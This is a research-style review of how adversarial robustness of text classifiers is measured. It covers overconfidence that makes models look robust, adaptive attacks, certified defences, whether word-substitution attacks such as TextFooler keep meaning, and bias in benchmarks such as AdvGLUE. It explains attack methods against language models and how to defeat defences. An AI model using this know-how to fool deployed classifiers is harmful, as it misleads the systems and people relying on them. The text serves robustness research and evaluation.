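Anyone who can read the raw scores can undo the scaling by dividing them by ten. Even the probabilities still show the change, because 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1. The probability of the losing label rises from 4 × 10^−18 to 9 × 10^−14, and an attack that tracked its logarithm would detect the gap shrinking from 40 to 30.

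### The experiments on miscalibrated models

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on trained classifiers. They divided the classifiers' raw scores for each label by a number called the temperature. A temperature far below 1 makes a model extremely confident, and one far above 1 makes it report nearly equal probabilities for all labels.

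Their main experiment used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the film-review sentences of the MR dataset. The ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 89.0% and an average confidence of 97%. The overconfident copy gave the same answers with an average confidence of 99.98%. The table shows accuracy under four attacks, including DeepWordBug, which misspells words:

| Attack | Ordinary model | Overconfident copy | Overconfident copy, attacked after rescaling |
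|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |

For the last column, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that made the model's probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. They ran the attack on the rescaled model, then gave the altered texts it found to the overconfident copy. Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared, as it should have, because the two models differed only in their reported confidence.

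The researchers also checked whether overconfidence had changed TextFooler's ranking of words. The correlation between its rankings for the ordinary model and for the overconfident copy averaged 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. Overconfidence affected BAE much less than the other attacks, perhaps because more of BAE's successes come from a single replacement, which needs no guidance.

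The size of the illusion varies by dataset. Overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News, but only from 5.8% to 16.6% on tweets labelled with one of six emotions.

Developers can also create this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT, a training method that had shown promise for images, and found that its models were almost always nearly 100% confident. They traced this to gradient normalisation, a step that gives every training update the same length. Updates normally shrink as a model's errors do, so fixed-length updates presumably keep pushing the raw scores apart after the model has learned the right answers. DDi-AT scored 56.5% under TextFooler before rescaling and 18.4% after. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training gave 47.2% before rescaling and 18.8% after.

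Some gains remain after rescaling. PGD, a defence that disturbs word vectors during training, scored 19.9% without gradient normalisation, both before and after rescaling. Its advantage over the ordinary model was only two points, but overconfidence didn't cause it.

Two obvious checks for the illusion of robustness can fail. One is to test the suspect model on texts that fooled an ordinary model. The DDi-AT model still classified 52.5% of the test items correctly after TextFooler had altered them to fool the ordinary model, so this check would have missed most of the problem. The other is to use a fixed test set made with surrogate models, which could miss it for the same reason.

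Recalibrating once and trusting the result can also mislead. For a copy with an average confidence of 50.00007%, fitting the temperature in the usual way barely changed accuracy under DeepWordBug, which went from 32.2% to 31.5%. When Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, accuracy fell to 22.0%. Platt scaling, a different recalibration method, made this copy look far more robust, with an average accuracy of 70.3% under TextFooler. An evaluator should therefore try several temperatures and report the lowest accuracy found.

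This remedy requires access to the raw scores. An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities may be unable to rescale them, so overconfidence can be a real obstacle to some attackers. But it does not hinder attacks that use only labels, and it does not mean the model understands language better, since the same rewordings still fool it.

### Defences need attackers who know about them

Rescaling is a simple adaptive attack, because the attacker works out why the usual search fails and changes it. Without adapting the attack, an evaluator can't tell whether a defence removed the model's mistakes or only broke an assumption the original attack relied on. Carlini and colleagues had already called for adaptive tests in their 2019 guide to evaluating robustness. An attacker can study a defence after its developer has settled on it.

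As a defence, Raina and colleagues also proposed dividing the raw scores by a high temperature during training, so that the model learned to produce much larger scores, and then using the scores undivided at test time. With a training temperature of 200, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before rescaling and 26.8% after it. The comparable model trained without the high temperature scored 18.8% after rescaling. The defence therefore seems to improve accuracy by 8 points, rather than the 38 suggested by its accuracy before rescaling.

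One proposed explanation for the gain from raising the temperature is that larger gaps between scores make answers harder to flip. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every score by ten also widens the gaps but changes no answers. Raising the temperature also didn't help in every case. On the full AG News training set, raising it from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

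The same defence came out on top in a later benchmark. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared seven published defences and one of their own on six datasets. They used a training temperature of 10 and ran TextFooler and TextBugger at their default settings, and they describe no rescaling before the attacks. Raina and colleagues tested the same temperature on the same film-review dataset, but rescaled first. The table compares accuracy under TextFooler:

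| Model | Wang and Lin, ordinary training | Wang and Lin, temperature 10 | Raina and colleagues, ordinary training | Raina and colleagues, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% | 35.3% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| RoBERTa | 6.8% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% | 47.8% | 18.8% | 23.2% |

The defence gained 31 to 38 points in one study and 4 to 5 in the other. The missing rescaling is the most likely main cause of this difference, though differences in training details and starting figures may also have contributed. Wang and Lin's ranking of defences is unreliable until someone repeats it with rescaling. They say the defence works because it corrects overconfidence, but in Raina and colleagues' tests this kind of training made models look much more robust than they were.

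Wang and Lin's own variant, TTSO++, adjusts the temperature for each text by adding half the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature can only vary between 10 and about 10.35. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to make much difference, and TTSO++ beat the fixed temperature by only one to three points on MR under TextFooler.

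Inconsistent testing is another problem that can inflate scores. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that developers had tested their defences against few attacks and under very different settings, so it compared eleven defences under three attacks with common limits. Each attack could consider at most 50 substitutes per word and had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. It could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review. The defences had no access to the attackers' synonym lists.

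The choice of attack greatly affected how two defences compared. On news classification, MixADA, which blends altered texts into the training data, had an accuracy of 37.5% under TextFooler, while PGD had 24.8%. Under BERT-Attack they were nearly equal, with 39.1% for MixADA and 39.4% for PGD. A paper that reported only one of these attacks could have presented PGD as clearly worse than MixADA or about as good, depending on the attack.

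Li and colleagues also capped the number of queries at 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 queries for an average news item. They argued that almost no model stays accurate under massive numbers of queries. The cap makes the comparison fairer, but the score applies only to an attacker limited to that many queries. Li and colleagues left out the genetic and particle-swarm searches partly because these did poorly under the cap, although such searches often find more failures when they have more queries.

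Neither benchmark adapted its attacks to each defence, nor did Hauser and colleagues when they tested their random-replacement defence. The risk also applies to newer language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence overcame most of the 12 recent language-model defences they tested, many of which had faced almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

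### A zero from a model that ignores its input

A classifier that labels every review "positive" has a clean accuracy of 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. No rewording can change its answer, so every attack has a success rate of zero and its robust accuracy is also 50%. BERT's robust accuracy on film-review sentences under TextFooler was 11.5%, so this useless classifier beats BERT on both measures of robustness. A reader can tell that it is useless only from its clean accuracy, and only if they know that guessing would also score 50%.

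This matters for *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, which reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks never succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a text-generating model from Google. The paper describes the last two as remarkably resilient. Its published counts suggest a different reading:

| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attacks attempted | Successes |
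|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 48% | 48 | 45 |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 35% | 7 | 7 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 35% in one table, 20% in another | 7 | 0 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | 35% | Not stated | 0 |

BERT scored 48% on 100 items from SST-2, a task with two labels, so it did no better than guessing. Wang and Lin's BERT scored 91.5% on SST-2 after fine-tuning. The 2025 paper describes no fine-tuning and calls its models pre-trained. A pre-trained BERT has no trained layer for choosing between "positive" and "negative", so the software normally adds one with random weights. If that happened here, TextFooler was flipping arbitrary answers, and the fall from 48% to 3% doesn't measure how well BERT handles reworded reviews.

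RoBERTa's attack success rate of zero is based on only seven attempts, because the test had 20 items and the attack skipped the 13 that RoBERTa had already got wrong. Even if BERT-Attack generally succeeded 35% of the time, it would fail all seven times in about one in 20 such tests. RoBERTa's clean accuracy was only 35%, so it may also have been giving nearly the same answer to every item, which would make it as hard to attack as the constant classifier. We can't tell from the published figures whether it was.

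It isn't clear which task RoBERTa performed. According to the paper, it answered questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, but the inputs averaged 8.7 words, which is far shorter than a typical passage and the same as in BERT's test with BERT-Attack. Flan-T5 was tested only with TextFooler and RoBERTa only with BERT-Attack, so no attack was used on all three models.

Properly fine-tuned models don't show this resilience. In Wang and Lin's tests, TextFooler cut RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 93.8% to 7.8%. So the zeros in the 2025 paper are no evidence that RoBERTa resists word substitution, and very weak evidence that Flan-T5 does.

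The paper also wrongly treats BERT-Attack's average of 240 queries per failed attempt on RoBERTa as a measure of the computation RoBERTa's defence required. The attacker makes those queries, and RoBERTa had no added defence. A high count doesn't prove robustness either, since a poorly directed attack also keeps querying.

### What a proof covers

Certified robustness most directly addresses the worry about weak searches, because the evaluator proves that no permitted rewording can fool the model. Jia and colleagues did this in 2019 by computing limits on the network's output across every combination of listed substitutes. If an item passes, no search over the same list can find a failure, so neither overconfidence nor a small query budget can inflate the result.

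The guarantee covers only substitutions on the list, so it excludes misspellings, insertions, full paraphrases and any synonym the list lacks. Li and colleagues point out that all but one of the certified defences they reviewed assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. The exception, RanMASK, repeatedly hides random words and combines the model's answers, so it doesn't need a synonym list. Its guarantee is statistical because it relies on a sample of the possible ways to hide words.

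Certified training also reduces accuracy on unaltered text. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that the method of Jia and colleagues lowered an LSTM's accuracy on such text from 89.1% to 77.6% for IMDB reviews, and from 74.7% to 54.3% for questions sorted into ten topics. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that another method, ARC, works well only for up to two substitutions.

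Bouri and Saoud tried to get robustness with less loss of accuracy. Their method finds a limit M on how steeply the network's output can change as an input number changes, and penalises large limits during training. If a substitution shifts one input number by an amount d, the output can change by at most:

M × d

The 2026 paper adds a limit T on curvature, meaning how quickly the steepness itself can change. Its bound for one input number is:

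M × d + ½ × T × d²

If M is 2, T is 3 and a substitution shifts the input by 0.5, the first formula guarantees that the output changes by at most 1, while the second guarantees only that it changes by at most 1.375. For the same network, the extra term can only loosen the bound, because M already limits the steepness everywhere, although Bouri and colleagues say that their method gives tighter guarantees. Penalising curvature in training may still help if it produces a network that has a smaller M or is harder to attack in practice.

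Bouri and colleagues' headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on the topic dataset, but their results table lists that number as a convolutional network's accuracy under the particle-swarm attack. It is therefore a search result, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and not a certificate. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud called certified in 2025 appears in the same table, also as a result of that attack. A certified figure would be the share of items for which the bound rules out every permitted substitution, and the table has no such column. The attack also took its substitutes from HowNet, while the paper defines permitted substitutes as near neighbours in a set of word vectors, so a proof for one list wouldn't cover the other.

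For the LSTM, the method computes the bound only for the network's last step in each reading direction. The bound limits how the last step responds to its inputs, but not how much a substitution early in the review has already changed those inputs.

The 90.7% also leaves out the items that the network originally got wrong. Bouri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 items that the model had classified correctly, so the constant classifier would score 100%. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a fairer comparison:

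| Convolutional network, particle-swarm attack | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, 2025 method | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Topics, 2026 method | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| IMDB, 2025 method | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB, 2026 method | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |

The reported gain of 23.4 points on topics shrinks to about 8. On IMDB the newer method falls behind, though it did better there with the LSTM, where clean accuracy dropped by only about one point. These calculations assume that the researchers measured both methods the same way, as their definition implies.

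### Models that ignore changes that matter

A model can also become too stable. If "The shop opens at nine" is changed to "The shop closes at nine", a model asked whether the shop opens in the morning should change its answer. Standard attack scores don't measure this, because they count only unwanted changes of answer. A model that stopped distinguishing "opens" from "closes" could keep the same score, and its score might even rise.

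Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if it changes its answer after an edit that leaves the right answer the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer after an edit that changes the right answer. On entailment and paraphrase recognition, they found that training a model to be less fickle can make it more obstinate. They propose training on both kinds of edit, so that the model learns to represent a text as similar to versions with the same right answer and different from versions with a different one.

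Poor synonyms make this trade-off worse. If an edit such as swapping "kid" for "girl" changes the right answer, training on the edited text with its original label teaches the model to keep its answer when it should change it.

A model may have to make the same mistake to be certified as robust. Suppose the list of permitted substitutes for "opens" includes "closes", as a list built from ordinary word vectors might. A model certified on the shop sentence must give the same answer for both versions, so it gets one of them wrong.

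A benchmark can catch both failures by testing each item with an edit that preserves the right answer and an edit that changes it, and giving credit only if the model answers both correctly. The constant classifier would then score zero, because it gives the same answer to both.

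## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

A test that pairs edits that keep the right answer with edits that change it needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Published estimates for TextFooler differ widely, and much of the difference arises because some measure whether the label stays the same and others whether the meaning does. Human judges gave 92% of its altered film-review sentences the original label, while Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of its successful attacks are valid. In sentiment tests, most of TextFooler's texts keep their label, but far fewer keep their meaning. In tasks where the answer depends on a particular name, number or condition, word swaps often change both.

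### The same label with a different meaning

A label captures very little of what a text says, so a text can keep its label even when an attack changes its meaning. In one news item, the PWWS attack changed "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". The headline no longer makes sense, but the item later mentions amino acids and proteins, so a reader can still label it as science.

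In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked survey participants for the sentiment of reviews that TextFooler had altered. The answers matched the original label 85.9% of the time, close to the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. But when participants compared altered reviews with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, the average was only 2.47 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

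The right standard depends on the claim. If the correct label is unchanged, an altered text can show that a sentiment classifier has made a mistake, but to show that the classifier fails to recognise synonyms, the text must also keep its original meaning. Some papers collect evidence for the weaker claim and then make the stronger one. For *LBA*, ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each attack on each of two datasets, and the paper treats their accuracy as confirmation that the attack preserves the original meaning.

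Studies of TextFooler's output have asked quite different questions:

| Study | What judges saw | What they had to decide | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Altered text | The label | 92% (reviews) and 85% (entailment) matched the original's |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | Altered text | The sentiment | 79–83% correct |
| Wang and colleagues (AdvGLUE) | Altered text | The label; four of five had to agree | 37% of the SST-2 texts they saw passed |
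| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Altered text | The sentiment | 85.9% correct |
| Jin and colleagues | Both versions | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar | 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 |
| Herel and colleagues | Both versions | Whether the meaning is similar | 8–43% accepted |
| Morris and colleagues | Both versions, changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserve the meaning, 1–5 | 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | One swap with some context | Whether the change preserves the meaning, 1–7 | 3.47 |
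| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both versions | Whether the meaning is preserved, 1–4 | 2.47 |

Converting each scale to run from 0 to 1 brings the last three results closer together, at 0.57, 0.41 and 0.49. These three teams asked directly about preserved meaning and got answers near the middle of the scale, while Jin's team asked about similarity and got answers near the top. AdvGLUE's pass rate is unusually low for a label check, but its annotators saw only texts that had already fooled three models, and they had to agree almost unanimously.

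### What 378 readers made of nine attacks

In most attack papers, very few people checked the altered texts. Eight of the earlier checks listed by Dyrmishi and colleagues used six judges or fewer. Their own survey had 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. They ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first saw altered and unaltered reviews one at a time. They gave the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a computer had altered the text. Later they compared altered reviews with the originals.

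| Attack | Sentiment correct | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Clarity (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 2.72 | 61.5% |
| GeneticAttack (a faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 3.06 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 2.26 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 2.40 | 63.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 2.34 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 2.64 | 50.6% |
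| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 2.88 | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 2.60 | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | – | 3.44 | 21.4% |

The two attacks missing from the table kept the sentiment about as well as TextFooler did.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.1% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. That overstates the damage, because people also disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. Suppose they misjudge sentiment equally often in both groups, and every invalid edit reverses the sentiment. The share of reversed texts is then the drop in accuracy divided by the drop that would occur if every text were reversed:

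(0.888 − 0.719) / (0.888 − 0.112) = 0.22

By the same calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's texts and 43% of BAE's now fit the opposite label. The accuracy figure for each attack is based on only about 210 answers, so the true share for TextFooler could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

CLARE, like BAE, takes its substitutes from a language model that fills in hidden words. Participants found both attacks' texts clearer than those from PWWS and less often suspected that they had been altered. But they could identify the original sentiment only slightly more often than by guessing. PWWS's sentences were clumsier but kept their sentiment more often, so a more fluent attack can produce less valid examples.

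The survey gave roughly equal weight to light and heavy edits, with up to 40% of the words changed, so its texts are not a typical sample of what the attacks produce. Heavier editing lowered the ratings for clarity and for how well the texts kept their meaning, but had no measurable effect on whether people identified the sentiment correctly. This is further evidence that a text can lose some of its meaning while readers still identify its sentiment correctly.

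Participants thought a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered reviews. Some of this was general suspicion, since they said the same of 21.4% of the unaltered reviews, and the questionnaire had told them that a program might have replaced some words. When they knew how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52.4% of the changed words. An odd-looking text can still expose a real error in a classifier, so these figures matter mainly when an attacker also has to convince human readers.

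The survey's results on grammar probably contain a coding mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people saw fewer errors in more heavily edited texts and were more suspicious of texts without errors. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant it had no errors. If the analysis counted each "yes" as an error, that would explain both of these odd results. It would also explain why CLARE has the highest share of texts with errors (53.8%) but the lowest share with newly added ones (16.4%). The paper's conclusion that grammatical errors don't make a text seem less natural is therefore doubtful.

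### Checking the substitutes against a dictionary

Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words. WordNet groups synonyms by word sense, but PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet, pools the synonyms for every sense of a word. For "recommend", WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. Only "commend" fits "I highly recommend it", but PWWS treats all three as candidates.

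Chiang and Lee measured how often replacement words kept the sense of the originals in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. They used software to guess the sense of each of the 26,600 replaced words, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense, as when "a scientist who analyzed his blood" became "a scientist who analyzed his lineage", and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

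They also examined the first 30 candidates that other attacks would consider for a word:

| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

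An average of 0.22 in 30 is less bad than it sounds. Zang's team found that WordNet supplies only about three candidates per word across all the word's senses, so even a perfect list of 30 would contain few synonyms for the right sense. The average also covers candidates before any filtering, not the words in the finished texts.

A dictionary test can reject good substitutes. WordNet divides senses finely, and if the software guesses the wrong sense, it counts a suitable synonym as a wrong-sense one. Some words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms may also work well in a particular sentence. Hauser's workers accepted a larger share of TextFooler's substitutions than of PWWS's, even though PWWS was the attack that used a dictionary. The test can also pass bad substitutes, because a right-sense synonym may not go with the words around it. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this problem, and they also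 acknowledge that nobody rated the words in the last column. They treat a WordNet match as a minimum requirement, but the ratings from Hauser's workers suggest that a substitute can be acceptable without one.

Even so, most of PWWS's replacements are not synonyms in context, according to both the dictionary and the human ratings. That undermines the attack as a test of whether models understand synonyms, although many of its altered texts keep their label.

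### How well the filters work

Poor candidates would do little harm if the filters removed them. Chiang and Lee tested the three kinds in common use.

The word-similarity test measured how well the cosine between two words' vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other candidates. A perfect filter would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5 if the two groups were the same size. The filter scored 0.98 against antonyms, as expected, because counter-fitted vectors are built to separate synonyms from antonyms. It scored only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, whose vectors tended to be closer to the original word's than those of right-sense synonyms were.

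One test replaced between one and ten words in news items and used the Universal Sentence Encoder to score each altered text's similarity to the original. The score fell by about the same amount for right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms and antonyms. Even when the replacements were common words chosen at random, the average score stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum score at around 0.85 or lower.

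The grammar checker, LanguageTool, also missed most of the errors in a simple test. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which it had found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool detected an average of 0.97 errors.

These weaknesses help explain why the stricter version of TextFooler often changes only the form of a word. Its high minimum for word similarity favours such changes, and LanguageTool fails to flag many of them. Chiang and Lee consider most of these changes invalid because they are ungrammatical. But a classifier that reverses its label for a review because of a wrong verb ending has still made a mistake, so this objection matters only if the test is meant to use grammatical text.

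Morris attacked the similarity filters directly, using a search that swapped at least three words for antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. In one film review, "may please those who love movies" became "may displease those who hate movies", and "young" viewers became "old" ones. The encoder still gave the two versions a similarity of 0.92.

Morris also compared the encoder with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using their context. BERTScore did better in his test with synonym and antonym swaps, scoring 0.71 against the encoder's 0.64. For each filter, he then compared how many of a classifier's failures an attack could find under that filter with how often a search could fool the filter itself. The encoder did better on this measure for all nine classifiers, though the difference was negligible for one. A filter's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore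 a poor guide to how it will perform inside an attack.

A competition in 2024 showed how far automatic scores can depart from human judgement. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how six teams altered texts to fool misinformation detectors. For the fact-checking task, judges compared 100 successful alterations from each team with the originals. The last column below multiplies the two columns before it, to estimate how often a team fooled the classifier and kept the meaning:

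| Team | Main kind of change | Automatic similarity | Classifier fooled | Meaning kept, according to people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters and word swaps | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Split words and altered characters | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
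| OpenFact | Word swaps | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and deletions | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

TextTrojaners had the second-highest similarity score but the worst result from human judges. The team's later paper, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), reports that the judges found that 63% of the team's texts had changed meaning and 30% made no sense. It suggests that this happened because a language model chose replacements to suit the context without regard to the original word, and because deleting words broke the sentences.

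Przybyła and colleagues chose fact-checking because small changes, such as 1990 to 1991, can alter a claim's meaning. Word swaps would therefore probably preserve meaning more often in reviews. The judgements were also difficult, and the first two judges' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.52. A third judge settled the conflicts.

Some benchmarks still rely on a similarity threshold alone. *destroR* (2025), which tests models on Bangla text, lists the lack of a human check as a limitation and says that its encoder can overrate the similarity of very short texts.

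### Language models as checkers

Another approach is to have language models answer the altered items and check whether they still reach the original answer. *DecisionRobust*, from October 2026, does this for decision models, which return an answer in a fixed form instead of writing text. The user supplies an instruction, material to judge and the form of the answer. The model picks an option, gives the probability that a statement is true, or returns a score on a set scale. Other software can act on the result directly, for example by sending a customer's request to the right department. Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, is one such model.

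The benchmark's developers ran eight text attacks on Jev, including TextFooler and SememePSO, and also altered sensor readings in some tasks. This produced 10,093 altered inputs from 1,332 test items. They gave the same inputs, unchanged, to five other decision models. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then independently answered each altered item without seeing the reference answer, and the item passed only if both gave that answer.

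The table shows how often at least one altered version turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. For the checked figure, that version also had to pass:

| Model | Success before the check | Success after the check | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacked directly) | 69.7% | 36.6% | 53% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 41% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 26% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 28% |
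| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 58% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 38% |

On four of the five other models, a smaller share of successes survived than on Jev. We would expect this if many edits changed the right answer, because such edits should change any competent model's answer. Bosun may be the exception because it is weaker. It answered 67% of the unaltered items behind the final test set correctly, while the other five models each answered at least 86% correctly.

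TextFooler's results against Jev varied enormously by task. For comparison, a language model also paraphrased each item four times without any feedback from Jev, and those paraphrases went through the same check:

| Task | TextFooler, before the check | TextFooler, after the check | Paraphrases, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30.6% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Spotting injected instructions | 34.8% | 15.7% | 1.1% |
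| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 83.8% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| Choosing the relevant passage | 95.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Predicting price movements | 85.9% | 2.8% | 7.0% |

On sentiment, 40% of TextFooler's successes passed the meaning check. On choosing passages and predicting prices, where TextFooler had looked most powerful, only about 4% passed, and it found no more valid failures than ordinary paraphrasing. The check didn't reject everything on these tasks, since the success rate of DeepWordBug, a misspelling attack, fell only from 16.9% to 12.7% on price movements. However, the numbers are small. TextFooler's 2.8% success rate on price movements after the check is two items out of 71, and Jev got 4.2% of the same items wrong at least once when the developers resubmitted them unchanged eight times.

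Together, the eight attacks and the sensor changes found more valid failures than paraphrasing in every group of tasks. The check therefore shows both that Jev has real weaknesses and that the raw scores exaggerate them.

A check of this kind can discard valid examples, because an altered text is rejected if even one checker gets it wrong. If each of two checkers wrongly rejects 10% of valid texts and their errors are independent, together they discard 19% (1 − 0.9²). The losses fall on the most difficult examples, so a weakness that the checkers share with the target model would never appear in the results. The check also came after the search had finished, so when the checkers rejected the text that TextFooler returned, the results didn't show whether a valid one existed.

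The check can also pass texts whose meaning has shifted. If "a dull film" becomes "a terrible film", both checkers should still answer "negative". A checker might guess the reference answer, or recognise a well-known exam question and answer the original version instead of the altered one.

For their final test set, the developers also checked whether the edits kept the meaning. GPT-5 compared each edited request with the original and rejected edits that changed facts, quantities, conditions or intent, even if the answer stayed the same. People then made the final decision on each text edit, but altered sensor readings got only the label check. The final set contains only 141 altered inputs, and the 36.6% figure comes from before this stage.

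The 36.6% figure is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often the attacks caused Jev to make a real mistake. One checker's error is enough to discard a valid text, but a text whose correct answer has changed passes only if both checkers return the old answer. However, the figure could well overestimate how often Jev fails on texts that keep the original meaning.

### What would settle the question

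The most useful study would have one group of people label each altered text without seeing the original, and another group compare the same text with the original and judge whether the meaning had changed. Both groups would also see unaltered texts and ordinary paraphrases, to show how often people disagree when no attack is involved. About 400 texts per attack and task would be enough to estimate the share that keep their label and the share that keep their meaning, each to within five percentage points. Judges in the 2024 competition showed moderate agreement, which suggests using more than two per text. Dyrmishi and colleagues came closest to this design, but they covered only sentiment in short reviews.

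The check on meaning should also be part of the search. A language model could screen candidates cheaply, and people could check the text the attack returned. If they rejected it, the attack would resume until it found an acceptable text or ran out of options. This would measure how often the attack can find a rewording that fools the model and keeps the meaning, instead of how often the first rewording that fools the model also keeps it.

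Substitutions written by people are a useful comparison. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants who swapped words by hand changed a classifier's answer about half the time. If independent judges found that most of these texts kept their meaning, poor synonym lists could not explain the models' failures. If the success rate fell to a few per cent when only texts the judges approved were counted, as it did for the stricter TextFooler on Yelp, the original high scores would mostly reflect bad substitutions.

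## Can scores be compared across models and years?

A benchmark could favour one model because of how its developers chose the texts, even if every altered text kept its meaning. Suppose two models each fail on 300 of 1,000 valid altered texts, with 90 of those failures shared. On the full list, both score 70%. On a test set containing only the 300 texts that one model failed on, that model scores 0% and the other still scores 70%. A test set made from the other model's failures would reverse the result.

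### Test sets built from particular models' mistakes

AdvGLUE has a milder form of this bias. Wang and colleagues chose most of its items because they had fooled surrogate models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which partly explains why BERT scores below chance. Random guessing gets about half of the items right on a two-label task regardless of how they were selected, but a model similar to the surrogates is tested mostly on items that those surrogates got wrong.

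A newer model can then gain points just by making different mistakes from the surrogates. T5 scored about one point lower than RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points higher on AdvGLUE. T5 may cope better with altered text, or its mistakes may overlap less with those of the surrogates, but the scores don't show which. DecisionRobust has the same bias against Jev, the only model the benchmark's developers attacked directly.

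The bias may even affect the third of AdvGLUE that officially was not filtered. Wang and colleagues report that two of the paper's sample items from this third, a question with a web address added and a CheckList question, fooled all the surrogates. BERT got only 24.2% of the distraction items right, which is very low for a model that only had to ignore a web address or "and true is true". People wrote the ANLI questions to fool BERT and RoBERTa, so those aren't neutral either.

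ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, which is counter-evidence because ELECTRA's pretraining differs from that of the surrogates. ELECTRA also did worse than RoBERTa on all five kinds of word-level alteration. But the whole gap comes from MNLI and RTE, where a labelling mix-up may explain ELECTRA's scores.

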